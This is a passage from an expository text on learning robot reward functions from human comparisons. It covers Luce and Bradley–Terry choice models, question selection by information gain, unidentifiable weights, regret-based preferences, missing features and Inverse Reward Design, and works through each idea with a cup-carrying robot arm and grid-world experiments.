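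The program samples values of z to get as many plausible reward networks as it needs, then uses them to choose the question with the highest information gain. Information gain is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the program knew which network was right. In the cup example, where the two candidate rewards gave path B probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, asking about paths A and B has an information gain of about 0.15 bits. Asking the person to compare path A with itself has a gain of zero, because knowing the right reward would not make the answer easier to predict. Information gain therefore avoids the flaw in volume removal, which scored this useless question higher.

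Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each learner received the eight initial comparisons and 60 more. The answers were synthetic, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The main measure was the probability the learned reward assigned to the answers in 3,000 held-back comparisons.

PreferenceEKF learned faster than three of the four rival methods (p < 0.001 for each): an ensemble of five networks, a network with randomly disabled units, and a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network. The fourth, which samples only the parameters of the network's last layer, did about as well (p = 0.064) but took about 13 hours to train, compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF.

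PreferenceEKF did not do significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones (p = 0.077), although the ensemble did. Most of PreferenceEKF's advantage over the ensemble must therefore have come from what it learned from each answer.

The 68 comparisons can't be fairly measured against PEBBLE's 1,400, because PEBBLE's agent had to discover how to walk. Zhou and Biyik's learners started with recordings that often included competent behaviour and had to predict answers about similar clips. For three tasks with camera images, Zhou and Biyik used more initial comparisons, 150 instead of eight, along with an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

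When Zhou and Biyik replaced the synthetic answers with answers from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted them well, and choosing the questions didn't help any of the methods. They think this is probably because different workers wanted different things, while the methods were designed to learn a single reward. People's mistakes may also follow a different pattern from the synthetic ones, which were generated with the same Bradley–Terry formula that the methods assumed. In either case, the gains measured with synthetic answers may not carry over to a group of real users.

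Zhou and Biyik also froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them, which is closer to the retraining test than the main experiments with PEBBLE or the 2017 method. Averaged over the 12 tasks, these policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. The five methods produced policies of similar quality, even though some of their rewards predicted the held-back answers much better than others. However, the policies learned offline, without trial and error, from the same recordings that had supplied the comparisons. Zhou and Biyik note that when the recordings show only experts, offline algorithms largely ignore the reward and copy the experts. A new agent that learns by trial and error performs badly at first, so the reward is applied to behaviour that may be unlike anything in the recordings.

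## What a choice among k options reveals about the reward

When a learned reward fails on a new desk, an obvious remedy is to collect better evidence by asking people more questions or richer ones. A designer with four weights and a researcher with a reward network can both do this, since both can show people four motions instead of two. How much this helps depends on which motions people see, because a choice gives information about the reward only where the options differ.

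### Luce's formula

Suppose the user also sees path C, which crosses a corner of the laptop. It is 1.3 metres long and spends half a second above the laptop, so under weights of (−1, −2) its reward is −1.3 − 1.0 = −2.3.

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only two options. The usual extension comes from Luce's axiom of choice, a theory from mathematical psychology in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of the reward, the probability of picking option i out of k is

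P(ξᵢ chosen) = exp(R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂)) + … + exp(R(ξₖ))].

With k = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For the three paths, the general formula gives probabilities of about 0.574 for path B, 0.285 for path C and 0.141 for path A.

Under this formula, the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on the other options. The user is about four times as likely to pick path B as path A, with or without path C. A program can therefore fit a single reward to a mixture of pairwise and best-of-k answers.

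### More options, more watching

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. It shows that the person prefers the chosen option to each of the other k − 1, but not how they would order those others, whereas a full ranking compares every pair.

| Question | Motions to watch | Pairs settled | Maximum information |
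|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Best of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 bits |
| Best of 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 bits |
| Full ranking of 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.58 bits |

If watching takes most of the user's time, best-of-k questions have little advantage over pairwise comparisons. A best-of-4 question and two separate comparisons both require watching four motions, and both can yield at most two bits. With eight motions, a best-of-8 question yields at most three bits, while four separate comparisons can yield up to four. The user also has to remember the first motion while watching the last, which is easy with one-second clips but hard with ten-second arm movements.

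A full ranking of the same four motions gives more information but requires more decisions. Ranking them by comparing two at a time may take five comparisons. Bıyık considers pairwise comparisons, best-of-many choices, rankings, and "scaled comparisons", in which people also indicate how much better one option is.

These figures are upper limits, and a badly chosen third option can reduce what the program learns. Path C is halfway between paths A and B in length and laptop time, so its reward is halfway between theirs whatever the weights are. A user who never makes mistakes would never prefer C to both A and B.

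Suppose the program again has to decide between the candidates (−1, −2) and (−1, 0). It gains about 0.15 bits by asking the user to choose between paths A and B. Adding path C raises the upper limit from 1 bit to 1.58, but the gain falls to about 0.11 bits. The user will pick path C nearly as often under one candidate (0.285) as under the other (0.324), so that pick does little to help the program decide between them.

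A better third option would be a path of 1.2 metres that spends 0.3 seconds above the laptop. If the user makes no mistakes and would accept up to p extra metres to avoid one second above the laptop, choosing path A means p is below about 0.29, choosing the new path means p is between 0.29 and 1.33, and choosing path B means p is above 1.33. The choice then divides the possible values of p into three ranges instead of two.

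### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Luce's formula extends to rankings if the user picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of ranking the paths B, C, A is then the probability of picking path B out of the three (0.574) times the probability of picking path C over path A (0.668), which is about 0.38.

Developers of language models often have people rank several responses to the same prompt, then split the ranking into pairs and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. For the three paths, multiplying the probabilities of B over C, B over A, and C over A gives about 0.36. The two results differ because the split treats the three pairs as separate answers, even though B's place above A already follows from ranking B above C and C above A.

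*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) covers learning from both pairwise choices and rankings of several options. If people's rankings follow Luce's formula, each pair within them follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so with unlimited rankings, a program would learn the same reward from the full rankings as from the rankings split into pairs. With limited data, splitting them generally uses the rankings less efficiently. It also makes a Bayesian program too confident, because the program counts partly repeated evidence as new. Using the full ranking formula can therefore reduce the number of questions needed, but it cannot recover preferences that don't show up in the rankings.

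### When two options are nearly the same

If the user sees only paths A and B, the probability of picking path A is about 0.20. Under Luce's formula, adding a copy of path B that runs one millimetre to the side lowers the probability of path A to 0.11, although the user still has essentially the same two options.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's desirability by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

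P(ξ chosen) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. If path B has an exact copy and path A resembles neither, the total similarity is 2 for both path B and its copy, and 1 for path A. Path B and its copy then count together as one option, and the probability of path A returns to 0.20.

Bobu and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention test. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a small grid. One group had one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group had the same left-hand route but three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, Luce's formula predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and the similarity-adjusted formula predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. This differed significantly from Luce's prediction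 (p < 0.05) but not from the adjusted one (p = 0.4), although the second group, with 37 people, was too small to rule out a modest error in the adjusted prediction.

The adjustment makes no difference to pairwise comparisons, because each option resembles the other equally. In a best-of-k question, the designer can largely avoid the problem by showing clearly different motions. The problem is harder to avoid when a robot treats a demonstration as a choice among all the motions the person could have made, since many of those motions are nearly identical. Luce's formula then makes the robot learn too little from a demonstration that resembles many of the alternatives and too much from one that resembles few.

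Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and tested whether the inferred weights depended on which alternative motions the program sampled. In the laptop task, the adjusted formula gave more consistent results than Luce's formula from a single demonstration when the program used 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but not when it used 300 or 1,000. Luce's formula was more consistent when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations. The adjustment is therefore better supported as a description of people's choices than as a general improvement to reward learning.

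### When the person considered a different set

Luce's formula also requires the set of options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper pack will infer that they like flashy packaging.

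The same thing can happen with the three paths. Suppose the user looks away while path B is on the screen and then picks path C over path A. This choice is evidence that the user minds the laptop, so it should raise the probability of (−1, −2) from 0.50 to 0.61. But a program that assumes the user saw all three paths will lower that probability to 0.47.

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which options a person chose from. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set of routes across a grid containing lava, while the robot assumed a different set. In most runs the mistake did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The worst results came when the robot's set included a better route than any the person had, but left out some of the person's routes. The loss then averaged about 2.1 points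 of true reward, compared with 0.2 or less in the two most similar conditions, and reached almost 25 in the worst run.

Such large losses can occur when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes but the robot assumes the alternatives were all better. To the robot, the person seems to have chosen the worst route available, so it may infer that they like lava and long routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt. For questions on a screen, a simpler precaution is to make sure the user has watched every option.

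### The laptop and the mug

Even if the user watches every motion and never makes a mistake, some differences in the reward may have no effect on the answers. Suppose a full mug stands beside the laptop throughout training, so close that every path the user sees passes over both for the same time or over neither. The robot has three features: metres travelled, seconds above the laptop and seconds above the mug. If a path is d metres long and spends t seconds above the two objects, its reward is

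R = w₁d + w₂t + w₃t = w₁d + (w₂ + w₃)t.

The last two features have equal values on every path, so only the sum of their weights affects the reward. Changing the weights from (−1, −2, 0) to (−1, 0, −2) therefore changes neither the score of any path nor the probability of any answer. This holds for best-of-4 questions and full rankings, even with a million answers from a perfectly consistent user.

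The difference appears when somebody moves the mug to another room. A straight path over the laptop now scores −3.0 under (−1, −2, 0) and −1.0 under (−1, 0, −2), while the detour scores −1.6 under both. So a robot using (−1, −2, 0) goes round the laptop, while one using (−1, 0, −2) carries coffee over it, although both learned from the same answers.

A Bayesian program that started with equal probabilities for the two candidates still has equal probabilities at the end of training, so it can report its uncertainty. A program that returns only one best set of weights may give no warning that the other candidate fits the training data equally well.

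A question in a new scene can distinguish between the two candidate sets of weights, which no question in the original scene could do. With the laptop and the mug at opposite ends of the desk, the user chooses between two one-metre paths, one that spends a second above the laptop and one that spends a second above the mug. A user with weights of (−1, −2, 0) picks the path over the mug with probability 0.88, and a user with weights of (−1, 0, −2) picks it with probability 0.12. The information gain is about 0.47 bits.

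### Designing the scene as well as the question

Someone has to know which objects to separate. CRED, the method of Tung and colleagues, automates this by searching for scenes and pairs of trajectories together. Like the earlier Bayesian methods, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Before each question, it repeats four steps:

1. Propose a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on the table.
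2. Draw several sets of weights from the current distribution and keep those that point in the most different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory in that scene under each set of weights.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and record the highest.

The user then compares the best pair from the best scene. The information gain, calculated as before, is also the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights.

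The laptop and mug example shows why the method must choose both the weights and the scene. In the original scene, the candidate weights (−1, −2, 0) and (−1, 0, −2) lead to the same plan, so the user has no alternatives to compare. If the objects are apart, the plans may differ, and the user's choice between them tests the two candidates directly.

Trying every possible scene would take too long, so CRED uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scenes already scored and uses that model to choose which to try next. The scenes are simulated, so nobody has to rearrange a real table.

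Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated tasks, with ten simulated users who each had different weights. CRED could change the wind in a lunar-lander game, move seven objects around the table in the coffee task, and change the road surfaces in a delivery task. They scored many combinations of feature values with the true weights and with the learned weights, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

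CRED's final correlations were 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for deliveries. It passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and ten for the table, while the delivery task took around 16 questions. A rival method planned with its current best estimate of the weights, added random variation, and stayed in one scene. It levelled off at a correlation of about 0.6 and ran out of informative questions after roughly eight.

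Removing either the scene search or the varied weights made CRED slower or less accurate. In most comparisons, searching for scenes worked better than picking them at random. In the delivery task, however, random motions in random scenes were competitive with CRED, so much of the benefit there may have come from variety, which a designer can get without an elaborate search.

In the user study, 25 participants answered six questions per task. Each participant tried CRED and two other methods. The table gives the median results.

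| | CRED | Random motions in random scenes | Best-estimate plans in one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (7 is easiest) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was more accurate than both other methods in both tasks, and every difference was statistically significant except its lead over random motions in the coffee task. Participants also found its questions easier. The random motions did not have to reach the goal, which gave them a wide range of feature values but made them harder for people to interpret.

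This is good evidence that well-chosen scenes help a robot tell apart preferences it would otherwise confuse. However, Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer and, like Palan and colleagues, built the intended reward from the learner's own features, so the study could not have revealed a missing feature. The search also takes a lot of computation because the program must plan several trajectories for every scene it considers.

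### What unlimited comparisons leave open

A reward network can give almost any score to any step of a trajectory, so it isn't obvious how much comparisons can determine about its output. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much unlimited data would determine if people followed the assumed choice model exactly. Their results apply to environments with a finite number of states and actions.

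In the most favourable case, people compare every possible stretch of behaviour, of every length, and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Their answers then determine the reward of every step that can occur in that environment. The mistakes reveal the size of the gaps between rewards. If a user picks path B over path A 80% of the time, B's reward must be about 1.4 higher than A's. If the user picked B every time, the choices would show only that B's reward was higher.

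This result depends on people comparing stretches of different lengths, but most systems show clips of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward then changes both clips' totals equally, so it doesn't affect which clip people choose. It can still change what the robot does. A reward of −1 per second until the cup is on the table makes the robot hurry, while a reward of +1 per second makes it avoid ever putting the cup down. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and suggest that it may be one reason why researchers often make every episode last the same time, which removes the problem.

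If people compare only complete trajectories from the usual starting states, their choices can't reveal two kinds of change to the reward. The harmless kind is potential shaping, which never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Without discounting, if moving the cup nearer to the user earns a bonus, moving it back incurs an equal penalty that cancels the bonus.

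The other change concerns steps the robot cannot reach during training. If a desk drawer is locked, no trajectory opens it, and a network may give opening it a score of −100 or +100 without contradicting any of the human's answers. When somebody unlocks the drawer, the robot's behaviour will depend on how the network happened to extrapolate. Testing the reward on more comparisons from the scene with the locked drawer will not expose the problem.

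Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward can fail when the objects stay the same but the effects of actions change. Suppose the robot slides the cup across a wet patch on the desk, and the cup stops safely half the time and reaches the edge the other half. One reward function gives −2 for either outcome. Another gives 0 for stopping safely and −4 for reaching the edge. Both average −2, so they give the action the same value while the desk is wet. Once the desk is dry and the cup always stops safely, the first function gives −2 and the second gives 0.

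Their theorem covers any evidence that depends only on such averages, or more precisely on the Q-function, which is the expected total reward from taking an action in a given state and then following a particular policy. Demonstrations by an expert who acts optimally are one example of such evidence. A reward function that fits this evidence could give any average rewards wherever the dynamics have changed. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

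Comparisons based on summed reward avoid this particular problem, because a person can judge the safe stop and the slide to the edge separately. More generally, Skalse and colleagues recommend combining data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar things undetermined, as in the simple case of the laptop and the mug.

### Choices that reflect regret

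People may not judge a clip by its summed reward. Suppose the cup is one metre from its destination on a clear desk, and the reward is −1 for each metre the cup travels. In one clip the arm moves the cup 0.3 metres towards the destination, and in another it moves the cup 0.3 metres away. Both clips have a summed reward of −0.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen, but most people would presumably choose the clip in which the cup gets closer.

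Knox and colleagues propose replacing summed reward with regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is the best total reward available from its first state, minus the reward collected during the clip, minus the best total still available from its last state. This is −1.0 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 0 for the clip that moves towards the destination, and −1.0 + 0.3 + 1.3 = 0.6 for the clip that moves away. If lower regret makes a clip more likely to be chosen, the same exponential formula as before gives a probability of about 0.65 for choosing the first clip.

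The two formulas also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A person who judges by summed reward will favour buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. Under the version of regret that accounts for chance, buying the ticket is still a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from crowd workers in a grid-based delivery game. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. They also proved that unlimited regret-based answers identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. These results favour regret as a description of people's choices, but people can judge regret only if they recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. The proof also covers only the environment in which people gave their answers.

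Most existing systems still fit summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what those systems learn if people actually judge regret. Their answer is an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V* is the best expected total from that state. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Regret is the negative of the advantages added up over a clip, so the network learns how good each action is compared with the best one available.

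In the original environment, this mistake can help. An agent that maximises the exact advantage has the same optimal policies as one that maximises the true reward, and it learns faster because each step's score already accounts for later consequences. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, agents also learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward.

Errors in the approximation can still keep the agent from finishing the task. If a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever to collect more reward. Knox and colleagues reduced such errors by adding zero-reward steps to the clips after the end of the task.

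The same idea has been applied to language models. Developers often treat each response in a conversation as a separate one-step task, which seems to ignore how it affects later turns. If people's choices reflect regret, the learned score already includes those effects, so picking the response with the highest score is a reasonable strategy.

However, advantages can be badly wrong once the dynamics change. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every second until the cup reaches its destination, and the fastest route during training is to the left of the laptop. Moving left then has an advantage of zero. If a box later blocks that route, the robot loses a point of true reward every second it pushes against the box, so it should go round the other way. But the old advantages still give pushing left a score of zero, and no action scores higher, so a robot that maximises them can push against the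 box for ever.

A network that takes in both the action and the next state could in principle learn to penalise the blocked move. But if moving left always succeeded during training, we cannot tell from the answers whether the zero was for the attempt or for the progress it produced. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies here too, because the advantage comes from the Q-function. Regret-based answers from the old environment therefore guarantee nothing about the learned reward where the dynamics have changed.

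Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation under new dynamics as a reason to learn the true reward instead, but their experiments did not test this. Learning a reward from regret-based choices is also harder than fitting summed rewards, because regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which the program has to estimate again each time it changes the reward.

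## When a feature is missing or changes its meaning

A list of hand-written features can fall short in three ways. The user may care about something that no feature measures, an object the designer never considered may appear, or a feature may matter in some situations and not in others.

### A notebook without a feature

Suppose path B, the detour round the laptop, spends one second above a notebook on the desk. The user minds coffee above the notebook even more than above the laptop. With weights of −1 per metre, −2 per second above the laptop and −3 per second above the notebook, path A still scores −3.0 but path B falls to −4.6, so the user picks path A with probability 0.83.

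The robot has features only for distance and laptop time, and is deciding between the candidate weights (−1, −2) and (−1, 0). The user would choose path A with probability 0.20 under (−1, −2) and 0.65 under (−1, 0), so when the user chooses A, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of (−1, −2) from 0.50 to 0.23. A second identical answer lowers it to 0.09. The user still minds the laptop as much as before, but the robot now assigns probability 0.91 to the candidate that ignores it.

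This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates, even if they all fit the user's answers poorly. The answers then change the weight of whichever available feature varies with the missing one, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Here the path that avoids the laptop crosses the notebook, so a user who doesn't want coffee carried over the notebook seems indifferent to the laptop. Once the user puts the notebook away, the robot will probably carry coffee over the laptop.

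In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey measured how much a missing feature harms reward learning. They simulated 500 users teaching a robot arm, each with a reward that was a weighted sum of three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. Each user gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. They compared DemPref, the Bayesian method that fits weights to known features, with an ensemble of three neural networks that computed the reward from the state, with no features supplied.

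Mehta and Losey scored each learner by how much less true reward its planned trajectory earned than the best possible trajectory. When DemPref had all three features, it lost less reward than the networks. They then withheld one feature from DemPref, repeated the test for each of the three features, and averaged the results. DemPref got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the hidden feature as information about the two it had. By the tenth comparison, the networks were significantly better (p < 0.05).

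Hand-written features also did well in their other simulations when the list was complete. A Bayesian learner with every feature did about as well as the networks when both learned from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons (p = 0.548). With only demonstrations and corrections, two feature-based methods matched or beat the networks when all the features were known. The networks received the same features as extra inputs, so the feature-based methods' advantage probably came from correctly assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of those features.

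When Mehta and Losey withheld one of the two features in that test, the networks did better than both other methods at avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright, even though one of those methods first had the user teach it the missing feature. In the third task, moving close to the table, the networks did better than the method that was taught the feature, but their advantage over the one that relied on its existing features was not significant (p = 0.074).

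These simulations probably exaggerate both effects. The true reward had exactly the form that the feature-based learners assumed, which helped them when the feature list was complete. Removing one of two or three features is also a large omission, and a designer who forgot the least important of ten would presumably lose less. Mehta and Losey report no test with the bowl or the ball moved, so the networks' success does not show that their rewards would transfer to a new scene.

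### When no weights fit

A robot with a fixed list of features may still be able to detect that something is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this with the rationality coefficient β, which measures how reliably a person acts on the reward. Many methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the reward weights. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes the person's actions look nearly optimal. If none does, the person seems to act at random and the estimate falls towards zero. A low estimate is therefore a sign that the reward may lack a feature.

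Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the size of β is meaningful only if the scale of the weights is fixed. The method therefore considers only unit-length weight vectors.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it gave most of the probability to the correct weights and a high β. After a real person's clumsier demonstration of the same preference, the robot still favoured the correct weights, but with a lower β. The third demonstration was perfect but kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot then spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights, with β at its lowest values.

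If the robot is working with someone on a shared task, it can stop and ask for clarification whenever β is low for every set of weights. If it is doing its own job near a person, it can discard a correction it can't explain and carry on. It can also apply Bayes' rule as usual. When β is zero, every set of weights makes the person's behaviour equally likely, so the robot's probabilities for the weights don't change.

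Corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the effort that the person wasted:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's distance from the table. If someone pushes the arm straight down, they waste little effort, so β̂ is high. If they instead turn the cup upright, they may lower the arm slightly by accident, but most of their effort doesn't change the distance, so β̂ is low.

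The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it has, and scales its change to the weights accordingly. Bobu and colleagues calibrated the conversion using corrections from people they had told what to correct. In the mug example, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table, and its path wavered up and down. Estimating β largely prevented this, but the robot still did not learn to keep the mug upright.

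Such a method can miss the problem in the notebook example. A user who picks path A twice looks perfectly rational under the weights (−1, 0), so β stays high. The robot gets a warning only if the answers conflict. If the user moves the notebook off the detour and then picks path B, the answer changes even though both paths have the same features as before. With one answer of each kind, both candidates fit best with β at zero. Even then, a robot that considers more weights can explain the conflict by assuming −0.6 per second above the laptop, which makes the two paths equally good.

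Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that this is more likely when it can consider a wider range of rewards. A flexible model can fit almost any single input, so the poor fit shows only across many varied inputs. They applied their method only to demonstrations and corrections, but they expect the principle to extend to comparisons between trajectories.

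### Terrain that the designer never saw

A robot needs input from a person to estimate β. If it meets an unfamiliar object while working alone, it can rely only on the reward it already has. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the scenes the designer had in mind.

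In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward in a world that contains only dirt, grass and the target, but the robot later meets lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it would have produced identical behaviour in her tests, so the fact that she wrote the first is no evidence that she did not want the second.

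To formalise this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training world. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w* for the true ones, the probability of writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average list of feature values that the robot would collect in the training world if it planned with w̃, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The training world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. The written reward therefore says nothing about the true weight on lava, and the robot's uncertainty about that weight stays as large as it was at the start.

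Exact calculation is impractical because it requires planning under every reward the designer might have written. In one approximation, the robot plans in the training world with the written reward, then treats the resulting plan as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger for a more skilled designer.

Knowing that a weight is uncertain doesn't help if the robot plans only for the average. Suppose a phone appears on the coffee desk, and the robot considers weights of −4, 0 and +4 per second above it equally likely. A straight one-metre path passes above the phone for half a second, while a 1.5-metre path avoids it.

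| Weight on the phone | Reward of the straight path | Reward of the longer path |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| +4 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Worst case | −3.0 | −1.5 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the straight path, as it would if it were certain that the phone did not matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise the worst-case reward instead, so it takes the longer path. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across plausible weights.

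Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps by counting how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest test, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never needed to set its weight. A robot that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot generally avoided it.

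A second test resembled the example of the side-by-side laptop and mug. Two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The training behaviour could not show which sensor the reward should depend on, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

The hardest test is closest to a real missing feature because the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, the cautious robot still largely avoided lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then wrote a reward for the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and it sometimes labelled lava as "target". A hand-engineered feature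 can therefore remove the information the robot needs to detect something new.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids harmless and good things. The coffee robot would make the same detour round a paper napkin as round the phone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the robot will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. Some later methods use a language model to match a new object to a familiar one.

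Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change which path has the highest average reward, but it can also change which path has the best worst case, and so which one a worst-case planner chooses. If the encoding gives one action zeros for every feature, the robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every set of weights it considers. Measuring each path against the average feature values from training worked best on the grid maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

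The method can represent uncertainty only over its set of candidate rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can include rewards the designer could not have written, which is how the robot could be uncertain about its reward for lava without a lava indicator. But the set must still include a reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would probably not separate lava from everything else, and the robot would again be missing a feature. The experiments also used rewards that the researchers had set or drawn at random, so they do not show what mistakes real designers make.

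### When the stove is off

A robot with the right feature may still go wrong if that feature's importance changes. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a stove that is off, should keep some distance as the stove heats up, and should stay well away when it is on high. The user cares about safety equally throughout, but distance from the stove contributes more to safety as the stove gets hotter.

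A single weight on stove distance cannot capture a preference that depends on the stove's temperature. If the user picks paths over the stove when it is cold and around it when it is hot, a learner with one fixed weight will settle on a value somewhere in between. The robot will then stay too far from a cold stove and go too close to a hot one. A designer who foresaw the problem could multiply closeness to the stove by its temperature, and the reward would still be a weighted sum. But they would have to do the same for every feature and every circumstance that might affect it.

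Forsey-Smerek and colleagues have people teach these effects instead. For each feature φᵢ, a small neural network takes in the feature's value and the full state s, and outputs a calibrated feature φᵢ′ between 0 and 1. With the stove off, the network should give every distance the same value. The reward is then a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁′(s) + θ₂φ₂′(s) + … + θₘφₘ′(s).

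To train the network, a person compares two states and chooses the one in which the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. They may judge that the robot respects this feature better with an empty mug close to the laptop than with a full mug at the same distance. The person can also call the states equal, as they might for any two positions near a cold stove. These ties are important because the network learns from them what to ignore. The fitting procedure is the same as for ordinary comparisons, except that φᵢ′ replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

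Because each question concerns one feature, the answers don't depend on how the person trades that feature off against others. The robot can therefore reuse a calibrated feature when it learns a new reward, and only needs to learn the weights.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated users and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The state had 23 numbers, and the learner was not told which two described the context, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. The rival methods trained a shared network on comparisons from one or more tasks, in the hope that it would also learn the effects of context. Every method first received the same number of training questions (300 when context affected all three features), then had to learn ten new rewards from a few comparisons each. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs of states that the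 learned rewards ranked correctly.

| Object carried | Calibrated features, 5 answers | Best rival, 5 answers | Calibrated features, 10 answers | Best rival, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Cup | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

The lead was generally larger, up to about 15 percentage points, when context affected only one feature and all the training questions could be about that feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many comparisons as its rivals to reach the same accuracy. That figure doesn't count the earlier training questions, so the reduction is most useful to someone who will teach the robot several rewards with the same features.

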